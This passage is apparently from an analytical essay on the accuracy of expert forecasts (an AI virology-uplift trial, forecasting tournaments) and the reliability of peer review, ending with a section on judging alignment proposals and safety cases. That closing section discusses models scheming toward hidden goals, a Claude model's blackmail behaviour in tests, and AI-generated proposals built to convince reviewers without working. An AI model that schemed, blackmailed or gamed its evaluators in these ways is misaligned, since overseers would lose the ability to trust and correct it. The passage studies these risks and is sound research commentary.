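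Other measures suggest that the models did help a little. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of them succeeded at the cell task, compared with 55% of those without it. A statistical model that pools all the tasks estimates a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

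Active Site's planning figures were less accurate than the panel's medians, even though the team had consulted experts and run pilots. The team also misjudged which steps would be hard. More than half of the novices kept cells alive without AI, although this step is supposed to depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working beside someone experienced. Novices did much worse than expected at assembling the DNA and producing the virus.

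### Which forecasters came closest?

Superforecasters gave the most accurate estimates of what share of novices could make a virus, and virologists the least accurate, even though virologists know the work best. Perhaps they have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But the two groups gave similar forecasts of the difference AI would make, at 8 and 10 points. As a ratio, the virologists' forecast of 1.3 was closer than the superforecasters' to both the raw result and the pooled estimate of 1.4. These figures compare group medians, so they don't show what the typical member of each group expected. The trial gives no good reason to prefer either group for forecasting the effect of giving novices AI, which is the kind of estimate needed to judge a mitigation.

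The ranking on success rates is also uncertain. Parry and colleagues report no comparison between groups that is statistically significant at the 5% level. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, superforecasters came out lowest and virologists highest in more than 75% of the samples, so the order may have differed in almost a quarter of them. All the forecasts were also about a single trial, so a group that habitually expects little of novices would have done well without knowing any more about biology or AI.

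### How the result changed estimates of risk

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Parry and colleagues looked separately at the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, though eight didn't change their answer.

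That is a small change, given that only a fifth as many people succeeded with AI as the panel had expected. It may still be right, because the question also covered skilled attackers and accidental leaks. If a forecaster attributed a third of the 0.3% to novices with AI, dividing that third by five would bring the total down to 0.22%, which is close to the panel's revised estimate. The panel's answers to hypothetical questions fit this reading. Its median estimate of outbreak risk was 1.3% if half of the participants in a future trial succeeded and 0.3% if only 5% did, so ten times as much success meant only about four times as much risk.

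A less flattering explanation is that people resist results they didn't expect. An abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023) describes an experiment in which PhD students, faculty and policy practitioners predicted the outcome of a field trial. Their predictions were too optimistic, and telling a random selection of them that a pilot had found no effect made little difference. People who called themselves experts on the subject were especially resistant to the pilot result. Forecasters in the Active Site survey weren't asked how much of the risk they attributed to novices, so the survey can't separate this explanation from the more charitable one.

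The panel's estimates of outbreak risk also moved much closer together. By then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial result, so conformity may explain some of this agreement.

### A test score that came five years early

Experts underestimated how fast AI would improve. The biorisk panel that estimated the value of safeguards also forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. This test has 322 questions on troubleshooting practical laboratory work, and 57 expert virologists helped to develop it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Most of the panel's members expected AI to match the best team after 2030. Williams and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also gained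 a second capability, giving good long-form answers to questions about biological threats.

Active Site's novices could use o3 from their first day in the laboratory. So experts first underestimated how well a model would answer questions about laboratory work, and then a partly different group of experts overestimated how much the same model and its rivals would help beginners do that work. High test scores may have contributed to this overestimate. AI does raise novices' test scores. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI averaged 28% on the virology test, compared with 5% for those without it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help novices far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

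However, the laboratory result may not last. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyses the participants' chats and shows that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If better advice matters more than practical skill, the forecasters will have underestimated AI, as the biorisk panel did.

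The early test score also raises the question of whether experts revise their estimates as much as their conditional forecasts imply. The median expert on the biorisk panel put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI had already done that when the Active Site panel gave a median estimate of 0.3%. The two panels had different members, so perhaps the second never thought the test mattered. Or perhaps experts who say an event would make the risk five times higher don't raise their estimates that much when it happens. Asking the first panel again would show which explanation is right.

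### Short-run questions from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a broader record, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Four of those 38 were about AI, and participants underestimated progress on all four. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

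| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups' errors roughly balanced.

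Superforecasters and experts both easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical individual in these groups did no better than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Those rules work well when most questions concern slow trends or unlikely events that then don't happen. They would work poorly for a technology that might break its trend. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on the AI questions, but there were only four, on closely related subjects, which is too few to conclude that specialists are better at forecasting AI in general.

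### Predicting experiments on people

Social scientists have compared forecasts with results many times. DellaVigna and Pope (*Predicting Experimental Results*, 2016 working paper, 2018 journal version) had nearly 10,000 online workers do a simple task under 18 sets of instructions that differed by about a paragraph. Some offered money, while others relied on psychological motives such as comparison with other workers. The researchers showed 208 academics the results for three versions and asked them to predict the other 15.

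As a group, the academics did well. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by 5% of the average score, while a typical individual missed by 8%. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individuals, and averaging only five forecasts gave much of the improvement. Academics with higher rank, more citations or publications on the topic were no more accurate, though the academics had expected citations to matter. Judged only on how they ordered the 15 versions by effectiveness, ordinary online workers did at least as well. The rank correlation between their average forecast and the results was 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

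People who predicted one version accurately tended to predict the others accurately too, and this was especially true of non-experts. Past accuracy was therefore a better guide to future accuracy than credentials were, at least for more questions of the same kind. The academics had also seen three real results before they started predicting, an advantage that a panel on AI risk never has.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found the same broad pattern in a much larger collection of 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was informative but overestimated the effects, and expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy. More confident forecasters were less accurate, so giving extra weight to a panel's most confident members could make its forecast worse.

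A 2021 study by Katherine Milkman and colleagues had a more discouraging result. Thirty scientists designed 54 four-week digital programmes to encourage exercise, and the team tested them on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. The team found that 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%, but outside judges could not predict which would work best.

The judges had a harder task than the academics in the effort experiment. Specialists had designed every gym programme to succeed, so the real differences between programmes were probably small. With an average of about 1,100 people per programme, chance would also have affected how they ranked. The correlation would therefore probably be low even if the judges understood exercise well. A pre-screened shortlist of AI safety proposals is probably more like the 54 gym programmes than the 15 sets of instructions.

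### Predicting which AI research will succeed

Tests of how well experts predict AI research results are closer to what a reviewer of alignment proposals does. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), 25 researchers read descriptions of pairs of methods with the same goal, such as two ways to bypass a model's safeguards, and guessed which method had done better in experiments. The 45 pairs covered five topics, including alignment. Five people judged each pair and spent about nine minutes on it. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance.

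Counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, raises the experts' accuracy to 60%. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons got 64.4%. With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%, so they may have some skill, but great skill is unlikely, at least for quick judgments on hard cases. The experts also often favored mathematically complex ideas that turned out to be ineffective.

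Individual researchers agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time. The majority includes the researcher's own vote, so even five people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority 69% of the time on average.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. GPT-5 chose the better idea 61.1% of the time, and a small model trained on past outcomes did so 77.1% of the time. The paper reports no human baseline for this set, so we can't tell from these figures how far ahead of experts the models are. But the results show that written descriptions contain usable clues about which idea will do better. Training on thousands of known outcomes helped models find those clues, and no human expert on catastrophic risk has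 had that kind of feedback.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) went further by having 43 researchers each implement one idea for getting better results from language models by changing the prompt. They spent 103 hours on average. AI had generated 24 of the ideas, and human researchers had written the other 19. Reviewers scored every idea from 1 to 10 beforehand, and new reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects.

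| Source of the ideas | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness once carried out | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |
| Human researchers | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 |

The reviews of the researchers' ideas show that a panel can be right on average and still be no help in choosing between ideas. The mean score hardly changed, but an idea's score before the experiments was almost useless for predicting its score afterwards. With so few ideas, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.5, and noise in both sets of reviews would have lowered the measured ones. The later scores are also reviewers' opinions, though informed by experimental results.

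The reviewers' comments help explain the changes. When they had only the idea, many reviewers assumed the method would work and considered how interesting it would be if it did. Once they had results, they noticed high computing costs, missing comparisons with rival methods, and gains that were small or absent. The survey of 27 mitigations by Uuk and colleagues told experts to assume good execution, so its ratings also leave out problems with execution.

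Experts failed to predict at least one result in alignment research. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, including the real ones, which the researchers rated as highly surprising. Surprise ratings are less precise than probabilities, but an expert panel asked about the side effects of such training would probably have missed the most important one.

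### From short-run accuracy to rare catastrophes

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on questions like these was unrelated to their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, so it doesn't show whose estimates to trust. Both camps may have forecast equally well, but a difference would be hard to detect even if one camp were badly wrong.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of 38 unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance of happening and another gives each a 1% chance. If the first is right, the probability that none of them happens is 0.999³⁸, or 96%. If the second is right, it is 0.99³⁸, or 68%. Seeing no disasters therefore hardly favours either forecaster, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. It would take about 300 such questions, all without a disaster, to provide strong evidence against the 1% estimate (0.99³⁰⁰ is 5%). The effect of a mitigation is even harder to check,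 because one that halves a yearly risk of 0.2% prevents, on average, one disaster in a thousand years.

Short-run results are more useful for checking single steps in an argument about risk. The biorisk panel estimated how much safeguards would help if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza. The Active Site trial suggests that mid-2025 models were far from having that effect. The trial does not show whether screening DNA orders would stop people who tried to make the virus.

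Forecasters have tended to expect too much from interventions, so a sensible starting assumption is that experts overestimate the share of the risk a mitigation removes. The same assumption doesn't carry over to estimates in percentage points, because experts have also underestimated how fast AI improves, and faster progress could mean a higher baseline risk. Suppose a panel puts the baseline at 0.3% and expects a safeguard to remove 60% of it, or 0.18 percentage points. If the baseline is really 1.5% and the safeguard removes only 20% of it, the reduction is 0.3 points. The panel would have overestimated the share removed by a factor of three but underestimated the reduction in percentage points.

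## How consistent are reviewers of papers and research proposals?

Reviewers usually judge a research proposal before anyone has carried it out, so there is no result to check their verdict against. But a second set of reviewers can judge the same work to see whether they agree with the first. Conferences and research funders have done this on a large scale. Their experiments weren't specifically about AI safety, but a funder who asks three researchers to score an alignment proposal is using the same method of review.

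### Two committees for the same papers

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes an experiment that the chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran on their own review process in 2014. They randomly divided the reviewers into two committees and had both independently review about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random. Authors of the chosen papers had to answer both sets of reviews, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee did.

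The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with more than five times as many papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports nearly the same result. The chance figures in the table are for committees that accept the same number of papers at random.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 26% | 23% |
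| Disagreement expected by chance | 39% | 35% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Disagreement on a quarter of the papers and replacement of half of the accepted papers describe the same decisions. The first figure can look less alarming because most submissions fail, so the committees agree on a large number of rejections. Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes had predicted disagreement on 25% of papers and Lawrence 20%. Many people in the field were still surprised, mainly by the figure for accepted papers.

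The 2021 analysis also suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. Suppose, as a simple model, that each committee's scores follow a bell curve, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.55, and each committee accepts its top 23%. The second committee will then accept 49% of the first one's choices, which is close to what happened. If both accept only their top 5%, the overlap falls to 28%. If a funder can support only one alignment proposal in twenty, and its reviewers are about as consistent as those at NeurIPS, a second panel would probably reject most of the first panel's choices.

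Cortes and Lawrence also estimated the sources of variance in individual scores. Differences between papers that all reviewers recognised contributed 1.28, differences in reviewers' general harshness contributed 0.24, and everything else contributed 1.27. Excluding harshness, about half of the variance came from opinions particular to one reviewer, so a single reviewer's reliability was 0.50. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the averages of two separate groups of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75. Each paper had at least three reviewers, but the committees' averages correlated at only 0.55.

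Cortes and Lawrence see the 0.50 and the 0.55 as a good match, but averages of several reviews should agree better than single reviews. Working backwards from 0.55 gives a reliability of about 0.29 for one reviewer, rather than 0.50. One possible explanation for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other before settling on their scores, and so shared opinions that the other committee didn't.

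*Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports that two individual reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at 0.36 at ICLR 2023, another leading machine-learning conference, and at 0.16 at CCN, a computational neuroscience conference. With reviewers as consistent as those at ICLR, the average scores of two separate groups of three would correlate at 0.63, slightly higher than the correlation between the NeurIPS committees' scores.

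### Similar flaws, different scores

Researchers cannot access the records of real grant reviews at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), so Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) simulated the process. They had 43 experienced reviewers score and criticise applications from a set of 25, all of which the NIH had funded. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that some were funded at once and others only after revision, so the reviewers were separating excellent proposals from good ones.

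The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* found that reviewers of the same application did not agree on its score. Each reviewer was consistent in how they turned weaknesses into points, but different reviewers penalized the same number of weaknesses differently.

Suppose two reviewers score proposals on the NIH scale, where 1 is exceptional and 9 is poor. Both find every weakness and apply their own standards consistently, but reviewer A starts at 1 and adds half a point for each weakness, while reviewer B adds a whole point. A proposal with four weaknesses gets a 3 from A and a 5 from B. A proposal with only two weaknesses gets a 3 from B, the same score A gives the one with four.

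The reviewers also disagreed in their written comments on the same application, so a fixed penalty for each weakness would not have solved the whole problem.

Discussion raised agreement within panels but not between them. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement in the project's four staged panels with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels, but it was −0.05 between panels. The panels spent about 31 minutes in total discussing how to calibrate their scores, and scores converged most in the panels that did this most. Four panels are too few to establish a cause, but each panel may have been working out its own standard. Consensus in an alignment panel after a meeting therefore gives little indication of what a second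 panel would decide.

### How many reviewers does a reliable decision need?

Three reviewers, a common number for a grant application, are usually too few for a reliable score. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) analyzed reviews of 48 NIH applications by 412 scientists. Each scientist reviewed three applications, so each application had about 26 reviewers, enough to separate differences between applications from differences between reviewers. The average of three overall impact scores had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 took 12 reviewers.

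A far larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), collected 134,991 reviews from real decisions by four Norwegian funders. The table compares three of these funders with the NIH study and ICLR, using the Spearman–Brown formula to fill in figures that the studies don't give. People often regard a reliability of 0.75 as good.

| Reviews | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of three reviewers' average | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
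|---|---|---|---|
| NIH applications | 0.08 | 0.20 | 36 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 0.40 | 14 |
| Research Council of Norway | 0.23 | 0.47 | 11 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 0.55 | 8 |
| ICLR 2023 papers | 0.36 | 0.63 | 6 |

The NIH had eventually funded every project in the study of its reviewers, so the applications probably differed less in quality than an ordinary pool would. That alone lowers reliability, so the NIH reviewers were not necessarily more careless than the others. Foundation Dam shows the same effect. Its reviewers gave the same application closer scores than reviewers at any of the other three funders did, but it had the lowest reliability because different applications also received very similar scores. European Marie Curie research grants may be another case. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that experts agreed closely even before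 they met, and suggests that this was partly because the proposals were generally so good.

Most of the disagreement that Hesselberg and colleagues found came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications, which is pattern noise or occasion noise rather than level noise. Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers by putting all scores on a common scale reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Reviews by subject experts showed about 15% more disagreement than other reviews, perhaps because experts notice more to argue about or because funders send them the most complex applications. Reviewers whose role required a more thorough assessment disagreed about 6% less.

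Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, for which three reviewers reached a reliability of about 0.3. For the significance of the research, even a reliability of 0.5 took 17 to 21 reviewers. The researchers suspect that reviewers judged investigators by counting publications and past grants, which is easy to do consistently but doesn't necessarily identify good projects. A panel on alignment proposals could likewise raise its reliability by giving high scores to well-known laboratories, without predicting any better which proposals reduce risk.

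### Do reviewers at least agree on the worst work?

Defenders of peer review often reply that reviewers can recognise bad work and disagree mainly about the middle, but accept-or-reject decisions alone can't show whether reviewers are better at recognising bad work. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the second committee rejected 85% of the papers that the first had rejected, and it would have rejected 77% of them by drawing lots. That is an improvement of 8 percentage points out of a possible 23, or about 35%. The second committee accepted 49% of the papers that the first had accepted, when chance would give 23%. That is an improvement of 26 points out of a possible 77, which is the same share apart from rounding. The two shares have to match whenever both committees accept the same number of papers, even if reviewers are better at recognising bad work.

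The bell-curve model better shows which papers are at risk of a different verdict. It uses the same correlation of 0.55 and acceptance rate of 23%.

| First committee's ranking of the paper | Chance that the second committee accepts it |
|---|---|
| Better than 99% of submissions | 74% |
| Exactly at the cut-off | 35% |
| In the middle of all submissions | 19% |
| Better than only 10% of submissions | 4% |

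Both committees will reject a very weak paper because it is so far below the cut-off, even if they disagree about exactly how weak it is. Disagreement can change the decision on strong papers as well as middling ones. Even a paper in the first committee's top 1% has about a one in four chance of rejection by the second. If the conference accepted 77% of papers, the committees would instead agree much more often on the best papers than on the worst.

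Grant reviews support this explanation. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, under a hypothetical funding cut-off, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Yet their scores were further apart on the poorer applications. One reviewer can rate a proposal fair and another rate it deficient, and both still reject it, while a difference between excellent and good can decide whether a proposal is funded.

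*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* tested the effect of weaknesses by adding them to a proposal. The share of reviewers who gave the most common score was half as large for the weakened parts as for the original version. But when reviewers scored the proposals again two weeks later, they were more consistent with their own earlier scores on the weakened parts. They apparently remembered the flaws but disagreed with each other about how much they mattered.

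### What peer review achieves

Peer review does contain information. At NeurIPS in 2021, a second committee accepted 49% of the papers that the first had accepted and 15% of those that the first had rejected. A funder can therefore use reviews to remove proposals with very low scores, but should not put much trust in small differences near the cut-off. Forscher and colleagues raise the possibility of a lottery among all proposals that meet a minimum standard.

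It is harder to show that reviewers choose the right work. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared review scores with citations, a rough measure of influence. The correlation was 0.05 among accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because accepted papers were selected largely by score, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to see. Reviewers also missed some very influential work, including a rejected paper that received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

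More consistency would not necessarily fix this. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that no type of paper is rejected everywhere. For an unusual alignment proposal, two funders with different tastes may be better than one very consistent funder.

Some disagreement about papers may not be error, because reviewers can reasonably differ over how to weigh originality against rigour. NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* found that even co-authors disagree about the quality of their joint papers, and suggests that there may be no objectively right answer. But if reviewers give different estimates of how much a safety proposal lowers the probability of a specific harm, at least one of them is wrong.

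### Ratings of AI research proposals

Two recent studies measured expert agreement on proposals for AI research, and one panel appears much more reliable than the other. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 228 expert ratings of 98 ideas, half written by people and half by AI, from earlier work by Si and colleagues. It repeatedly split each idea's ratings into two groups at random and compared the groups' averages. For novelty, the correlation was 0.26, or 0.42 after the Spearman–Brown adjustment, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.61. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had two experts score 50 AI-generated proposals and reports a correlation of 0.56.

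The 0.42 and the 0.56 measure different things. Most of the 98 ideas had only two ratings, so each half usually contained one person's opinion, and the figure comparable to the 0.56 between two individual experts is 0.26. The 0.42 is the 0.26 adjusted to estimate the reliability of the combined ratings. The same adjustment would raise 0.56 to 0.72, so the gap between the studies is wider than a comparison of 0.42 with 0.56 would show.

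That gap still doesn't show that the two experts were better judges. Their 0.56 is an average over seven qualities, including clarity, while the 0.26 is for novelty alone, which may be harder to agree on. Liu and colleagues also took their proposals from nine AI systems, and large differences in quality between the systems would make it easier for the experts to agree on a ranking. Level noise could have lowered the correlation in the other study, where different people rated different ideas, but not in this one, where the same two people scored everything. The samples are also small. With 50 proposals, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.33 to 0.73.

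Yu and colleagues also calculated agreement on feasibility, which is closer than novelty to what a funder of safety research needs to know. The correlation between the halves was 0.12, or 0.22 after adjustment, and the 95% interval ran from −0.17 to 0.47, so the experts may have agreed no more than they would by chance.

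## What makes alignment proposals and safety cases hard to judge?

Reviewers of an ordinary machine-learning paper can usually judge a method by whether it beat its rivals on a test. With an alignment proposal, they also have to judge whether a good test result means that a more capable model will behave well when it could do serious damage. The same problem arises with a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the risk.

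### Research with no clear test of success

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have tried to explain why. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, are mainly worried about a plan to hand alignment research over to AI systems, but much of their argument applies to human researchers too. It has four premises:

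1. Some research tasks have no clear test of success.
2. On some of these tasks, human judgment is systematically wrong.
3. Researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they measure stand-ins for it.
4. Pieces of evidence share assumptions, so it is a mistake to combine them as if they were independent.

If all four hold, a developer could end up with a persuasive safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

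Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if people can check the answer and experts reliably agree on it, as with proving a theorem. They call a task fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree about what a good answer looks like, as with deciding what a paper's results imply. Research on making models more capable has fewer fuzzy tasks than alignment research, because developers can train a model, run a benchmark and try again.

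Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people rarely get it wrong. Fuzzy tasks are harder to judge when people's errors all lean the same way, because a larger panel then doesn't help. The evidence for this premise is the thinnest of the four. Bowkis and colleagues cite mistakes from the history of science, such as the nineteenth-century belief in an aether that carried light waves. These mistakes show that whole fields can be wrong, but we can't infer from them how often alignment researchers are wrong, or in which direction.

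Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on later evidence to correct their mistakes, the way physicists did when experiments contradicted the aether, because a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may find out only after releasing it. It also isn't safe to give the model a chance to do real damage and watch what it does. Researchers therefore use honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how relevant those results are.

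Today's models do provide some feedback. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour is often easy to catch now, because models often state their intentions in their written reasoning. They doubt that methods tested on such models will still work on models more capable than people. This doubt is a forecast, and two experts who disagree about how likely the methods are to keep working will judge the same safety case differently.

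### Ten papers with one assumption in common

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the premise about shared assumptions by imagining ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The papers might all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could fail.

An invented example illustrates the size of the error. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% probability that the model is scheming. Each of ten papers is certain to report a reassuring result if the model is not scheming, and has a 50% chance of doing so if it is. All ten results are reassuring. If the papers are independent, a scheming model had a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten reassuring results, and the probability that the model is scheming falls to about 0.02%.

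Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all the tests would give reassuring results whatever the model was like. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten is then

$$0.8 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.2 \approx 0.2008,$$

and the probability of scheming falls only to 4.8%, which is almost 200 times higher. Another ninety papers of the same kind would barely change this figure. One study that tested the theory, and cut the chance of its being wrong from 20% to 5%, would bring the probability of scheming down to about 1.3%.

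Two experts who accept every result in the ten papers would still disagree by a factor of 200 if one read the papers as independent and the other noticed the shared theory. Some shared assumptions are obvious, such as two papers using the same technique, but others are hard to spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to make this worse, since copies of one model share their training and may make the same mistakes. Developers also train models to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss.

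### One experiment, three estimates of the risk

In an Anthropic experiment, dilemma training improved Claude's test scores but not its results on a broader audit. Three experts could accept both results and still give very different estimates of how much the training reduces risk.

Suppose they all think that, without the training, there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw and a 60% chance that the developer would notice such a flaw before release. The risk of releasing a dangerously flawed model is then 10% × 40% = 4%.

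| Invented expert | Chance of a dangerous flaw after training | Chance that the developer notices it | Risk after training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the test is close to the real danger | 2% | 60% | 0.8% | −3.2 |
| B: the audit is closer | 9% | 60% | 3.6% | −0.4 |
| C: the audit is closer, and the test no longer gives a warning | 9% | 30% | 6.3% | +2.3 |

A and C disagree even about whether the training helps. Repeating the experiment wouldn't settle this, because none of them doubts the numbers. They need evidence about which measurement better predicts behaviour elsewhere and how much developers rely on the test as a warning.

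A little evidence of this kind counts against A. Anthropic trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on similar dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models did. The later models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the dilemmas.

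A fix tuned on one test can still work elsewhere. In a later project, Anthropic had AI agents look for remedies for ten alignment failures, repeatedly adjusting each method to improve its score on safety benchmarks. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in open-ended audits. Anthropic still calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and the audits, like the benchmarks, are only indirect measures of alignment.

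### Is it easier to judge a proposal than to devise one?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that people could let AI systems generate alignment proposals because judging a proposal is easier than devising one. Many tasks have this property, such as sudoku, where checking a finished puzzle takes much less time than solving it. Leike added that if alignment lacked this property, people would also struggle to recognise good proposals written by humans.

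John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page documents a reviewer would find convincing describe something that works, because working is an additional and demanding requirement. A system that searches for convincing documents will therefore, he argued, mostly find bad ones. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, objected that the same argument would imply that nearly all convincing work by human authors is wrong, which it isn't. Wentworth answered that human authors can inspect their own reasoning as well as the finished document, and that it is harder for a person to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion.

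The share of approved proposals that work depends heavily on how the proposals came about. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals would work, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They approve 90 good and 90 bad proposals, so half of the approved proposals work. Now suppose that people writing proposals have learned what reviewers like, and half of the bad proposals pass. Reviewers approve 90 good and 450 bad ones, so only about 17% of the approved proposals work. The reviewers' past record would be a poor guide to the new batch, even though they are as careful as before.

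Leike distinguished a strong version of the claim, that people can avoid approving any bad proposals, from a weaker one, that people with AI assistance can judge proposals better than they can produce them. Leike thought the strong version was unlikely to be true. Missing a good proposal matters less than approving a bad one, because an AI system can generate more proposals. Christiano thought that tricking a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but harder when reviewers have plenty of time and help from well-informed critics.

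Wei Dai, a cryptographer who took part in the same debate, doubted that people would know when to stop reviewing. Dai guessed that designing a widely used cipher took about a tenth as much effort as learning what attacks a good cipher must withstand, and pointed out that nobody has yet proved the cipher secure. Christiano still thought it clear that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one. They may both be right, since one person can judge a cipher quickly only because many others have spent decades finding attacks. Alignment reviewers have no comparable list of known attacks.

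Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, suggests that how hard alignment research is to judge depends on its type. Some work aims to improve a metric, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Empirical alignment research is more like biology, where people have to interpret experiments but can test their interpretations with further ones. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about judging both. Conceptual research includes theories of how AI might become dangerous and overall safety strategies. People mostly evaluate it by thinking and arguing, and long-running disputes in philosophy and politics suggest that they do this poorly.

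This distinction is useful, although many proposals fall on both sides of it. The Claude experiment measured misbehaviour, but deciding how much that misbehaviour matters for catastrophic risk is conceptual. Carlsmith acknowledges that a safety case is also partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many experimental results into one estimate of risk. Empirical work can also be hard to judge. The researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues did no better than chance at picking the more successful of two AI methods, but they hadn't seen the experiments, and Carlsmith's optimism rests largely on being able to run them.

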